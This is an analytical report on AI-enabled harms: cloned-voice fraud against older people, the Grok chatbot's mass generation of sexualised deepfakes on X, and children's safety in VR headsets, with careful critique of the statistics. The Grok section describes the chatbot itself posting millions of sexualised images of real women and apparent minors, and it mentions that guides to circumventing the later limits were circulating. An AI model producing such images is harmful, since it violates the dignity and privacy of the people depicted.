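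The averages also don't show whether older people are worse at detecting cloned voices. Of the listeners who gave details about themselves, 68% were 18 to 34 years old, and 90% rated their hearing as good or better. Hearing loss could plausibly make clones more convincing to people in their eighties, but finding out would require testing people that age.

In an earlier experiment, Barrington and colleagues asked listeners about authenticity as well as identity. According to *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust*, listeners recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time and took it for the real person's about 80% of the time. Differences in voices and software could explain why the 80% figure is higher than Tang and Groh's 59%.

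Voice cloning doesn't reproduce all speakers equally well. In *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026), listeners rated clones of accented speakers as less like the originals but easier to understand. A cloned voice of a grandson with a strong accent might therefore sound suspiciously clear, though a worried grandparent could attribute that to a good phone connection.

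### Targeted, defrauded, and for how much

People who say that fraud mainly hits older people often conflate how often criminals target them, how often they lose money, and how much they lose. The best American figures are much better evidence of how much older people lose than of the other two.

People aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025 and reported losing $7.75 billion, according to HousingWire. PPC Land gives the totals for all ages as 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion. From these:

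Share of complaints from people 60 and over: 201,266 / 1,008,597 ≈ 20%

Share of losses: 7.75 / 20.877 ≈ 37%

Average loss per complaint: about $38,500, against $16,300 for everyone else

Americans over 60 are roughly a quarter of the population, so they don't complain unusually often, but they do lose unusually large sums. People in their thirties and forties together reported $4.6 billion in losses, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, finds the same pattern in the reports it collects. ConsumerAffairs' *Scams declined in 2024, except for seniors* summarises the FTC's finding that older adults report fraud less often than younger people but typically lose far more each time.

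About 6% of the older people who complained to the FBI lost more than $100,000 each, which raises the average loss and makes it a poor guide to an ordinary case. The FTC (2025) reported to Congress that older adults' reported losses rose from about $600 million in 2020 to $2.4 billion in 2024, mostly because of losses above $100,000.

The FBI's figure for 2024 was $4.9 billion, twice the FTC's for the same year and age group. Victims choose where to complain, and some complain to both agencies, so adding the two figures would count some losses twice.

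The widely available figure of 37% for the rise in older Americans' losses, given in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, is probably a mistake. HousingWire puts the rise at 59%. Compared with AARP's figures for 2024, just over 147,000 complaints and nearly $4.9 billion in losses, complaints rose by 37% and losses by nearly 60%.

Under-reporting affects each measure differently.

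| Question | What the figures show | Likely effect of missing reports |
|---|---|---|
| How often do criminals target older people? | Very little, since these are complaints and not a count of attempts | Most failed attempts are missing |
| How often do older people lose money? | They file about a fifth of FBI complaints and report fraud to the FTC less often than younger adults | Their true rate could be higher if shame keeps more of them silent |
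| How much do they lose? | Over a third of reported losses, with a high average | The total is too low, but the average may be too high if people with small losses don't bother to report |

Estimates that adjust for unreported losses vary enormously. The FTC's upper estimate of older Americans' losses in 2024 is $81.5 billion, according to Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*. That is 34 times what they reported, and it depends almost entirely on how few victims are assumed to come forward.

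### How much of it involves AI

Complaints that mentioned AI made up 2.2% of all complaints to the FBI in 2025 and 4.3% of reported losses. These figures cover all ages and much more than cloned voices, since the FBI's examples include fake social profiles and identity documents, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Excluding investment fraud, the AI-related losses were about $260 million, and emergency calls with cloned voices can account for only part of that.

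The count misses cloned voices that victims never suspected, but it may also include skilled human impersonators whom victims took for AI. The first error is probably larger, but no one can tell from complaints alone how much larger.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates the true cost of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about seven times the reported amount. Its estimate for all online crime is about the same multiple of reported losses, so the AI estimate seems to be based on the general rate of under-reporting, without separate evidence on how often victims fail to notice that AI was used.

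### Faked video in romance and investment fraud

Older Americans lose far more to investment fraud and romance scams than to fake emergency calls. In 2025 they reported losing $3.52 billion to investment fraud and $584 million to romance scams, respectively 41% and 63% of the totals for all ages from IC3, the FBI's complaint centre. Most of these frauds may not involve deepfakes.

An AI-generated persona can deceive a victim for years. A court in Ningyang, China, convicted a 36-year-old married woman who had used face-swapping and synthetic recordings to pose as a wealthy 20-year-old. 深圳新闻网's *36岁已婚女子AI换脸冒充20岁“白富美”诈骗* (2026) reports that her online relationship with the victim lasted six years and cost him more than 130,000 yuan. It ended when debt collectors looking for her phoned him. In a Shanghai case, the supposed young woman doctor was a 65-year-old suspect with nearly 7,000 AI-made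 videos online, according to 长江云新闻's *65岁老太用AI装年轻美女医生骗17万* (2026). The victim became suspicious after five years, when she had still never met him and he had used up his savings.

Neither account gives the victim's age, so the cases show how the method works but not how it affects older people. In both cases, the fraud was discovered because of something about the money before anyone detected it from the face.

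Scammers also use faked video in emergency scams. 王 (2026), in *孙子”成了数字人，视频里哭碎心*, describes a video of a weeping "grandson" asking for money to pay damages. Meng cites media reports that Chinese police had solved over 300 face-swap frauds by September 2026, involving more than 500 million yuan. That averages over 1.6 million yuan a case, far more than the grandparents above lost, so the total probably includes large investment or business frauds.

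None of these frauds used a photorealistic avatar. Meta plans to offer Hologram calls in which a caller's voice drives their avatar. An impostor who got into the grandson's account might need only a cloned voice to make the grandson's face move too, though this is a prediction.

### When the fraudsters come back

Paying once can make a person a target for further demands. Cao reports that a grandmother in Beijing surnamed Zhang paid 80,000 yuan for a supposed injury, and that the fraudsters phoned the next day to ask for another 30,000. The Montreal ring also allegedly called some victims several times, according to WBHM's *Dozens of Canadians are charged for scamming American grandparents*.

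A recovery scam follows an earlier fraud with an offer to get the stolen money back. The callers pose as law firms or officials, and in one scheme as staff of the FBI's complaint centre. ASIS International reports more than 10,500 complaints about recovery scams in 2025 and an estimated $1.4 billion in losses, or about $133,000 per complaint. The offer is believable because the caller may know details of the first fraud, and because someone who has just reported a crime has good reason to expect a call from an investigator. A cloned voice could help the caller impersonate a particular investigator. In October 2026, police said scammers had copied a specific sheriff's voice (Cole, 2026, *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*).

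### What raises the risk besides age

Age may matter partly because it goes along with savings, loneliness, bereavement or failing memory. Two lawyers interviewed by Cao blame living alone, unfamiliarity with AI, savings, and devotion to grandchildren, but they are describing victims they know of. To show that a trait raises the risk, a study would have to compare victims with people of the same age who got similar calls and didn't pay.

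Savings are the easiest factor to reason about because they limit how much a person can lose. If a 30-year-old with $5,000 and a 75-year-old with $200,000 each lose half their savings to a scam, the older person loses 40 times as much without being any more gullible. Savings must therefore explain some of the difference in the FBI's figures, and comparing losses as a share of wealth would show how much.

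The cases offer some support for isolation as a risk factor. Zhang discovered the fraud by talking to relatives and calling her real grandson, and Wu's other two victims also learned the truth from their families. So isolation may matter most by letting a fraud run longer. But the emergency scam can't work on someone with no one to rescue. The most exposed person may be a grandparent who loves a grandson but seldom speaks to him, since she knows less about where he is or how he sounds now.

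Bereavement could matter more in romance fraud. AARP's *AI Scams Reach New Threat Levels* describes a widow who thought she had found love online with a woman who sent images and videos of herself. A bereaved person may want company and may have lost the partner who would have questioned a payment. One story can't show how often bereavement plays a part.

These cases don't show whether cognitive decline raises the risk, because the reports don't say how well the victims' memory or judgement worked. Someone who forgets warnings, or forgets having already paid, would plausibly be easier to defraud repeatedly. But being deceived doesn't imply decline, since Tang and Groh's mostly young listeners also accepted most clones.

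### Family passwords, calling back and bank delays

The case for household precautions rests mostly on single incidents and expert advice. In one of the most useful incidents, the victim tried to check a message but was still deceived. In August 2026, a woman surnamed Chen in Yangzhou got a WeChat message about a government subsidy from a friend's account. She was wary and called the friend on WeChat. 紫牛新闻's *女子遭遇语音诈骗银行卡险被掏空* (2026) reports that she recognised her friend's voice, relaxed, and entered her bank details on a fake website. Criminals had taken over the friend's account, so her call had gone to them. They took 1,399 yuan before she phoned the friend's mobile and discovered the fraud.

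Calling back works only if the call reaches the real person, so the police advise hanging up and dialling the number saved in one's own contacts, never the number on the incoming call. If the relative doesn't answer, the fraudster's story may still seem true, because it usually includes a reason the relative can't be reached. In Florida, the caller said the police had taken the daughter's phone. The next step is to ring another family member, even if the caller has demanded secrecy.

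A family password is useful when nobody can reach the relative, and police and the Taiwanese experts both recommend one. However, someone has to remember it while frightened, and a fraudster can avoid the question by passing the phone to a "lawyer", as the Montreal ring allegedly did. Families should therefore require the password before paying anyone, even if the caller doesn't claim to be the grandchild.

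Banks can create time for these checks. *外孙”来电竟是AI模拟 闽侯公安快速拆穿骗局* (福州日报, July 2026) describes an older woman in Minhou who hurried to the bank with 20,000 yuan in cash after a call from her "grandson". A fraud alert sent a police officer there. He helped her reach her daughter and then her real grandson, who was fine, and she kept her money. The case shows how an interruption can work, but not how often it does or how many customers such alerts delay needlessly.

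One of the lawyers in Cao's article wants a cooling-off period for all transfers by customers over 65 or 70. That would burden millions of competent people. Delaying large payments to new recipients, whatever the customer's age, would be fairer. Neither measure would have stopped the frauds in Huangshi, Beijing or Gaoyou, where someone came to collect cash. To catch frauds like these, a bank would have to question customers when they withdraw the money, and it can do nothing about cash they already have at home.

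Phoning the grandson on his usual number is free and protects people whether the fraudster asks for cash or a transfer. It would work equally well against a photorealistic avatar, since copying the grandson's face and voice doesn't let a fraudster answer his phone.

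## Sexual deepfakes of women and children

A sexual deepfake can humiliate the person it depicts even when every viewer knows it is fake, whereas voice-cloning fraud works only if the victim believes the voice is real. Sexual deepfakes are a form of non-consensual intimate imagery, which covers real and faked sexual images of a person, made or shared without that person's consent.

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X used the chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexualised pictures, which Grok posted publicly. The two main estimates are 1.8 million and 3 million pictures in under two weeks. The pictures appeared on ordinary screens, not in mixed reality, but the episode shows that many people will sexualise a stranger's likeness when it takes only a one-sentence request.

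### From a new button to millions of pictures

Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence. People can use it privately in an app or on a website, or publicly through its account on X. Anyone can mention that account in a reply to someone else's post, and Grok answers in the same thread, where the post's author and readers can see it.

The fullest record of what happened is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the report of an investigation under Canada's privacy law for businesses. In spring 2025, xAI let users ask the public account to make pictures, and about a month later to edit existing ones. In July it brought in an image model that better preserved the face in the original photograph, which is useful for ordinary photo editing but also kept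 the person in an altered picture recognisable. On 23 and 24 December, a new button on pictures on X, including other people's, began taking users straight to Grok's editing tool.

The companies told the Commissioner that they learned of the sexual misuse and began investigating it on 28 December. Grok's account also posted an apology that day for a sexualised picture of two girls, whose ages the post put at 12 to 16.

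The surge came three days later. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), traces it to 31 December, when Musk shared a joke picture of himself that Grok had made. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

So the companies knew of the problem before most of these pictures existed. They could have switched off image editing until they had fixed the problem. Instead they searched for and removed offending posts, and introduced their main technical restrictions on 8 January.

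| When | What the companies changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Only paying X users could get images from the public account. xAI says the account also began refusing to make sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people | Private use in the app and on the website |
| 14 January | xAI says it extended the refusals to all versions of Grok | A week later, the Times reported that the app and website still made sexual content in private |
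| By June | Non-paying users lost most image-making in the app and on the website, and xAI improved its detection of minors and of requests to alter clothing | Dozens of sexual deepfakes were still on Grok's website |

The June finding comes from a Wired investigation summarised in Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). The pictures showed celebrities and an American politician. Their presence online doesn't prove that Grok made them after the restrictions, though Clubic also reports that guides to getting around the limits were circulating openly.

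The changes reduced the problem on X. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, found people in minimal clothing in 53% of a sample of Grok's pictures from 25 December to 1 January. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the group's figure was close to 10% by 13 and 14 January. X reported in March that Grok's sexual-content violations had fallen by about half, but it didn't give the starting number, so nobody outside the company could tell how many remained.

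### How the estimates were made

Conger and colleagues used two AI models to analyze 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One model identified images of women, the other classified those as sexual or not, and the reporters checked a selection by eye. They estimated that at least 41% of the images were sexual images of women, a figure they called conservative, and applied that share to the 4.4 million images.

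The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images instead. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces its results:

Sexualised images: 12,995 / 20,000 ≈ 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million

Sexualised images that probably showed children: 101 / 20,000 ≈ 0.5%, or about 23,000

A random sample of 20,000 is large enough to make the first figure very precise, with a sampling error of only about 30,000 images either way. The figure for children is based on 101 pictures, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

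The estimates depend far more on how the researchers classified the images than on chance. The CCDH counted images of anyone, including men, in a sexual position or in revealing clothing such as swimwear, while the Times counted only images of women. That explains some of the gap between the Times's 1.8 million and the CCDH's 3 million, and the Times's caution probably explains some of the rest.

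Musk sued the CCDH in 2023 over its earlier research on X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending when the Grok figures came out. Readers who distrust the CCDH because of this dispute can still look to the Times's separate count, which is also very large.

Both totals may include pictures that users requested of themselves or of invented people, so neither is a count of non-consensual intimate imagery. The CCDH didn't say how many of its images lacked consent, according to an AFP report carried by LexisNexis. In a smaller study described by the Guardian, a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts, and nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual pictures of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. Lack of consent was evidently common, but 500 posts can't establish what share of the millions of images lacked it.

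People have stated the figure for children with more certainty as they repeated it. In December, Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, wrote of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. But 23,000 is a central estimate, not a minimum, and the CCDH counted sexualised pictures of people who looked like children, a broader category than the legal definition of abuse material in some countries.

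Bouchaud's sample gives a lower share. Software classified 2% of the 20,000 images, or about 400, as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked those by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal clothing, some of them very young. That is 0.15% of the sample, less than a third of the CCDH's 0.5%. The periods the two studies cover overlap by only a few days, and Bouchaud's ended just as the surge began. The studies also used different definitions, and no software can reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. The true number of sexualised images of children on X could easily be several thousand above or below 23,000, though even the lower share would mean thousands of images.

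### Why three million images are not three million victims

An image count rises each time somebody makes another picture of the same person. Conger and colleagues mention a forum for sexual deepfakes, now closed, where researchers found 43,000 videos of 3,800 people in 2023:

43,000 / 3,800 ≈ 11 videos per person

If Grok's users had made 11 pictures of each woman, the Times's 1.8 million images would show about 160,000 women. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because the forum's members and X's users may have behaved quite differently. Forum members can spend years on the same few celebrities, so the number of women would be higher if X's users more often chose new strangers. But many users on X could also target the same person, which would lower the number. Bouchaud found at least five degrading or sexual requests from users under one post in which a teenager had shared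 her own photograph.

There are also fewer perpetrators than images. The 20,000 pictures in Bouchaud's sample, sexual and otherwise, came from about 8,500 users.

The number based on reports from the public is much smaller. By 6 March, X had removed 126 posts containing intimate or child abuse images after reports from users in Canada, where it has about 8.8 million daily users. This count includes only posts that someone noticed and reported and that X then removed, and a woman who never saw an image of herself couldn't report it.

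All the large estimates also leave out what people made in private. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had no reliable way to count harmful deepfakes from its app and website. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and gets them removed, had linked the app to sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

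The totals therefore overstate the number of people harmed on X and exclude everyone harmed elsewhere. Surveys of people's own experiences come closer to counting victims, but they also exclude anyone who never found out.

### Who was in the pictures

In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people shown in minimal clothing presented as women. Across the whole sample, the median apparent age was 22.5 for women and 31.5 for men. 92% of the women looked younger than 30, compared with 40% of the men.

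The people requesting pictures appear to have been mostly men. Among requesters whose profile picture showed a face, software classed 83% as male, and first names gave almost the same result. Only about 30% of requesters showed a face and 27% gave a recognisable first name, so the rest could be different, though it would be surprising if they reversed the pattern.

Only 6% of the images showed a public figure the software could recognise, and the six who appeared most often were all men, including Donald Trump and Lionel Messi. That figure covers every kind of picture, including harmless jokes, and the software would have missed minor celebrities. Even so, most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users or little-known influencers. Conger and colleagues also found both well-known performers and everyday users among the women whose pictures Grok altered.

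A public profile may still carry risk. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament in late September 2026. The sites were known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures or intrusive photographs of women in public life. The search linked 46 of the women (one in six) and four of the men (about one in 110) to such material.

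"Linked" covers a lot, as the breakdown shows. A member can appear in more than one row.

| What the search found | Members |
|---|---|
| Manipulated sexual images that were still online | 8 |
| A page about the politician with a link to an image-making tool | 22 |
| Another active page, source material or a request under the politician's name | 11 |
| A search result with nothing findable behind it | 37 |
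| A search result from a site that the authorities had shut down | 26 |

The eight members with images still online were all women, about 3% of the women in the parliament. Some leftover search results may never have led to a picture, because such sites sometimes use a famous name only to attract visitors. The one-in-six figure is therefore best read as the share of women members whose names appear in connection with sexual deepfakes, and 3% as the share with sexual deepfakes that a name search could find that week. Both could be too low, because a name search misses pictures that aren't labelled with a name.

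An earlier audit of national parliaments by the same group found a 33-fold gap between women and men, which widened with political seniority. Prominence therefore seems to raise a woman's risk. Most of the women in Grok's pictures could still be private individuals, who far outnumber politicians and have no press office to notice the pictures.

### What it does to the people shown

The Commissioner concluded that a fake picture is information about a real person, even if the body is invented, because the picture appears to be about somebody identifiable, who bears the consequences. The report lists damage to reputation and mental health, lost work, bullying, grooming and sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images. The Commissioner judged the risk of such harm to be very significant, but the report doesn't measure how often it happened to the people in Grok's pictures.

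Shultz and colleagues cite a figure from HateAid, a German organisation that supports people attacked online. Among women in politics who had experienced digital violence, 22% had considered leaving political work completely. Digital violence includes threats and insults, so deepfakes can't account for the whole figure, and it counts women who considered leaving, not those who left. Still, if faked images account for even a small part of it, they harm the people these women represent as well as the women themselves.

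The public setting probably made matters worse, because Grok's answer appeared in the same thread as the request, often under the woman's own photograph, where her friends and followers could see it as soon as she did. When one woman demanded on 5 January that a sexualised picture of herself be removed, writing that she had never given permission, she had to do so in front of the same audience.

Pictures, or traces of them, can also stay online long after the first shock. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still up on 15 January. Search results for ten members of the European Parliament still pointed to a deepfake site nearly four months after the authorities had seized it. Anyone who wants to be sure that a picture is gone has to keep looking for it, and so keeps seeing it or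 traces of it.

### What regulators had decided by December 2026

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok in January. Canada, Britain and the European Union carried out longer investigations, but only Canada's had ended in a finding.

In June, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that X and xAI had broken the law by using people's photographs for sexualised deepfakes without valid consent, and for a purpose that a reasonable person would consider inappropriate. The companies argued that users bear the main responsibility because they decide what happens to the photographs when they type their requests. The Commissioner answered that the companies had built the tool, ran it as a business and collected the pictures that went into it.

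The Commissioner's argument is stronger. People who ask for sexual pictures of strangers are certainly to blame, but X had the same users on 1 January and 14 January. The main change between those dates was to the product, and the share of pictures with people in minimal clothing fell from about half to a tenth. xAI's privacy assessment had listed sexual exploitation as a possible misuse and rated the occasional sexualised deepfake a low risk. It didn't cover the possibility that large numbers of users would try to make them at once.

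The finding has had limited effect. Commissioner Philippe Dufresne recommended suspending Grok's image tool until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. They refused, but agreed to his other recommendations, including an annual independent audit. The case remained unresolved in June, and IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* quotes Dufresne as saying that his office lacks the power to enforce the law effectively.

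Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, can do more, but it hasn't yet reached a decision on X. It opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 12 January and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, after X had fixed a separate weakness in its measures to keep children from seeing pornography. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom can't investigate the standalone Grok service for making illegal images because the law doesn't cover that. This makes the private app harder to regulate than the public account, which left visible evidence.

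The European Commission also had not reached a decision in its investigation by 3 December. Vergnolle notes that none of the three yearly risk reports X had filed, as EU law requires, assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse images as a low risk. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week, and Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs another rule when it hasn't enforced the ones it has.

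That is a fair question for X, but it is less convincing for the sites that Shultz and colleagues searched, which are small, often based outside the EU, and exempt from the duties that X neglected. The researchers want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to share responsibility, because those businesses are easier to find than an anonymous site owner.

In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies over sexualised images on 23 November, under consumer-protection laws. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports Virginia's claim that the companies deliberately kept safeguards weak to attract users, and that limiting image-making to paying customers "simply made that generation profitable". SpaceX Super Intelligence replied that such images have no place on its services and that the people who make them should face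 prosecution. It has sued users at least three times. No court has ruled on the states' claims, which rely heavily on press reports. Separate laws cover removing such images and punishing the people who make them.

### What a three-dimensional likeness would change

Grok made flat pictures, so what follows is a prediction about photorealistic avatars, based on how the systems work.

Sexual avatars could be made from the same photographs as sexual deepfakes. Li and colleagues at Meta can already build a full-body avatar from a handful of pictures, though only in the laboratory, and many people have posted that many holiday photographs. The Canadian report found that nobody who posts such a picture reasonably expects a stranger to turn it into a sexual one. They would hardly expect it to be made into a moving avatar either.

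A Codec Avatar can be viewed from any angle, so a single stolen or forged likeness could produce any number of images. The number of images is already a poor guide to the number of victims, and it would become almost useless for that purpose.

It would also weaken one of the main tools for removing known abuse images. Companies including xAI compare files with lists of digital fingerprints of pictures that investigators have already identified. Each new view of an avatar is a new picture, so its fingerprint is not on any list. Moderators would have to find and delete the avatar itself, which might be stored on an abuser's computer.

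Unlike a fake picture, which stays the same once made, an avatar can move live, so an abuser controlling one could make the target's double respond to the people around it. After the session, there might be no file for the victim to report or for a moderator to check. A recording would help, but only if somebody had made one, and the victim may not want a recording of sexual abuse to exist.

In social VR, a woman could also come face to face with a deepfake avatar of herself while her friends watched, much as women on X found the pictures under their own posts. Such a meeting could distress people more than a flat image does. Pero felt that a Meta avatar was almost in the room with him, but one journalist's impression is weak evidence.

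A woman could also be sexualised in this way while she is present, without knowing it. If each person's headset draws the avatars it receives, an altered headset could show its wearer a sexualised version of her while everyone else saw her ordinary avatar. As with private use of Grok's app, there would be no public post for her to find or for a regulator to examine. Children who use social VR face this risk too, and it is separate from the risk that someone there will groom them.

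Avatar makers could check consent more easily than xAI. The Canadian report acknowledges that a general-purpose chatbot may be unable to practically check the consent of everyone in every photograph. An avatar company could obtain consent during enrolment, when the owner is normally present, and refuse to load any lifelike avatar that hadn't been enrolled this way.

That would stop a stranger from bringing in a double made from someone's holiday photographs, provided the platform accepted no avatars from elsewhere. But people could still copy an avatar that its owner had enrolled properly, as VRChat's users have done with cartoon avatars for years. The platform would therefore also have to control what other people can do with a genuine avatar, including whether they can change its clothes or body. Those limits would have to be in place on the day the avatars go on sale, because Grok's users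 produced millions of pictures in little more than two weeks after the new button appeared.

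## Children and other vulnerable users in headsets

Little research supports the claim that avatar impersonation endangers children more than adults. Wilson and colleagues write that minors and other susceptible people may face higher risks from it, citing Tariq and colleagues. Tariq and colleagues argue that minors are particularly vulnerable because they are inexperienced and know little about online safety, but they offer no data. In that passage they cite only a 2021 article by David Kleeman about children's part in the metaverse, to show that many players are young. They were also discussing dangers in virtual games generally, from malware to bullying, rather than impersonation in particular.

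Wilson and colleagues state the claim slightly more firmly in their introduction, citing a 2021 paper by Maloney, Freeman and Robb on why teenagers use social VR. A study would also have to compare teenagers with adults to support the claim.

The claim could still be true. It combines three things that need separate evidence:

Risk = exposure × susceptibility × severity

Exposure is how often someone tries to deceive a child with a false avatar, susceptibility is how often the attempt works, and severity is how much harm follows. Children could face a higher overall risk even if only one of these is higher. If they met impostors half as often as adults and were equally easy to fool, but suffered three times the harm, their risk would be one and a half times as high. (These figures are invented.)

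### How many young people use headsets

About a third of American teenagers own a headset. Florida Atlantic University's *Dangers of the Metaverse and VR for U.S. Youth Revealed* reports a survey by Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin in which 41% of boys and 25.1% of girls owned one. The survey covered 5,005 pupils aged 13 to 17, so it provides no data on younger children.

Many teenagers who own a headset do not use it every week. The Cyberbullying Research Center's *Metaverse risks and harms among US youth* cites a separate March 2024 poll by the investment bank Piper Sandler, in which 33% of teenagers owned a headset but only 13% used one weekly, up from 31% and 10% six months earlier. These figures are now more than two years old.

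Hinduja and Patchin also found that almost 19% of respondents had experienced sexual harassment, more than 18% had had personal information published without their consent, and 22.8% had been "catfished", meaning that someone used a false identity to deceive them, typically for romance. HomeWord's *Dangers of the Metaverse and VR for US Youth Revealed*, a reprint of the university's announcement, reports a figure of 18.1% for grooming (winning a child's trust in order to abuse them) or predatory behaviour.

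It matters whether these are percentages of all teenagers or only of those who use virtual reality. The announcement doesn't make this clear, but 44% reported hate speech, which is more than the share who own a headset. Science News Explores' *For teens, virtual reality worlds aren’t all fun and games* describes several of the figures as shares of teenage VR users, which makes more sense. If the 18.1% applied only to headset owners, it would represent about 300 of the 5,005 pupils:

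5,005 × 0.326 × 0.181 ≈ 295, or 6% of the whole sample

If it applied to everyone, it would represent about 900. The true number could be between the two, since some teenagers use a headset they don't own.

Catfishing is the closest of these harms to avatar spoofing, but it usually involves an invented person. The survey figures don't show how often someone posed as a teenager's friend or relative. They also don't show that teenagers fare worse than adults, because the survey included no adults.

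An internal Meta survey gives some idea of what users in general experience. Jason Sattizahn, who researched the safety of Meta's headsets until 2024, told a US Senate subcommittee that 44% of Meta's VR users had reported some kind of harm within three weeks (*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, 2025). In the same research, 23% of women and 9% of men reported verbal sexual advances. This survey and the one of teenagers can't be compared directly because they asked different questions and covered different time periods, but they give no reason to think that harassment in headsets is mainly a problem for the young.

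Teenage girls report more sexual harassment and grooming than teenage boys, although fewer girls own a headset. Being a girl may therefore raise the risk of sexual harm more than being 14 rather than 24 does, though neither survey is enough to establish this.

The strangers children meet in social VR mostly appear as cartoon figures rather than photorealistic avatars, and few children are likely to own a Vision Pro. For now, adults are probably more exposed to impersonation through realistic avatars, though that could change when cheaper headsets get them.

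### Why age limits don't hold

According to TechRepublic's *Did Meta Cover Up Child Safety Risks in VR?*, Meta says its VR products are for people aged 13 and over, and it added default protections for teenagers in 2023. Meta has also opened its headsets to children aged 10 to 12, a change it called Project Salsa internally. In his written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) says Meta went ahead although child-safety experts had advised it to study the effects first. By his account, an internal document described the change, which leaves Meta fewer under-age users to find and remove, as an alternative way to deal with regulators' pressure over under-age accounts.

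Children get past the age limit by giving a false age or by using an older person's headset or account. Cayce Savage, who led Meta's research on young people's safety in virtual reality until 2023, testified that parents often see no need for an account with the child's real age (*Statement of Cayce Savage*, 2025). She also said that Meta had refused to develop avatars for different ages, so a child on an adult account looks like an adult to everyone else.

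It is hard to say how many children use virtual rooms. The figure that 80 to 90% of users in some rooms were under ten comes from a question by Senator Marsha Blackburn that cites leaked Meta documents. It is an upper figure for those rooms, not an estimate for all of Meta's users. But children were known to be present. TechRepublic describes an internal study from August 2021 in which some adults said they were uncomfortable meeting children there.

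Sattizahn suggests that Meta verify the age of anyone who opens an adult account, and perhaps use biometric data to check who is wearing the headset. Age verification would stop children from opening adult accounts, and the biometric check would stop them from using an account that an adult had opened.

| Check | Child who gives a false age | Child using a parent's account | Impostor using the owner's headset |
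|---|---|---|---|
| Typed date of birth | Gets in | Gets in | Gets in |
| Proof of age when an adult account is opened | Stopped, unless an adult helps | Gets in | Gets in |
| Scan that matches the wearer to the account's owner | Gets in, unless the scan also estimates age | Stopped | Stopped |

The scan would protect both children and avatar owners. Without it, a ten-year-old who borrows a parent's headset might appear in a meeting with the parent's photorealistic face. Strangers would then have even less reason to suspect they were talking to a child than with a cartoon avatar. But the scan would require Meta to handle sensitive data about children's bodies, and Sattizahn says the company doubted it could do that legally.

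A company could also ban minors from making photorealistic avatars. Impostors would then have no official avatar of a child to steal, but the rule would depend on the same unreliable age data. It also wouldn't stop anyone from building a child's double from the many photographs that parents and schools post.

### The dispute over Meta's research

The most serious evidence about children in headsets comes from Savage and Sattizahn's testimony in September 2025. Savage said it was not uncommon for children to be bullied, sexually assaulted in virtual form, or asked for nude photographs. She had seen this herself and heard about it from teenagers and parents. She could not say what share of children experienced it because, she testified, Meta would not let her do that research.

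Roll Call's *Whistleblowers tell Senate panel Meta hid VR harms* (2025) reports that, when asked for a proportion anyway, she estimated that any child in a social VR space would come across something very inappropriate. Her estimate is an experienced researcher's impression, and "something very inappropriate" covers everything from an obscene joke to a sexual approach, so it can't be compared with the 18.1% who reported grooming.

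The dispute is sharpest over an interview in Germany. According to Sattizahn, a teenage boy said strangers had sexually propositioned him and his younger brother in Meta's headsets (Serino, 2025, *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee*). Sattizahn said his supervisor ordered the recording deleted, and the final report left out the specific allegations.

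Meta called the claims at the hearing "nonsense" and said they were based on selectively leaked documents. It said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on subjects including young people's safety. It also said privacy law requires companies to delete information from children under 13 if it was collected without a parent's verifiable consent. Sattizahn replied that the researchers had not interviewed the younger child or collected anything that identified him, and that the mother had agreed to the conversation.

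The number of studies doesn't address the accusation that lawyers shaped what researchers could ask and report. Sattizahn says he and his fellow whistleblowers carried out many of the 180 studies themselves. The privacy argument is a better reply, though outsiders can't fully judge it without the interview records. Even if Meta had to delete a child's data, it would not obviously have to leave an anonymous finding out of its report. The testimony is good evidence that adults approached children in headsets, but it doesn't show how often this happened, and neither witness described an adult impersonating someone the child knew.

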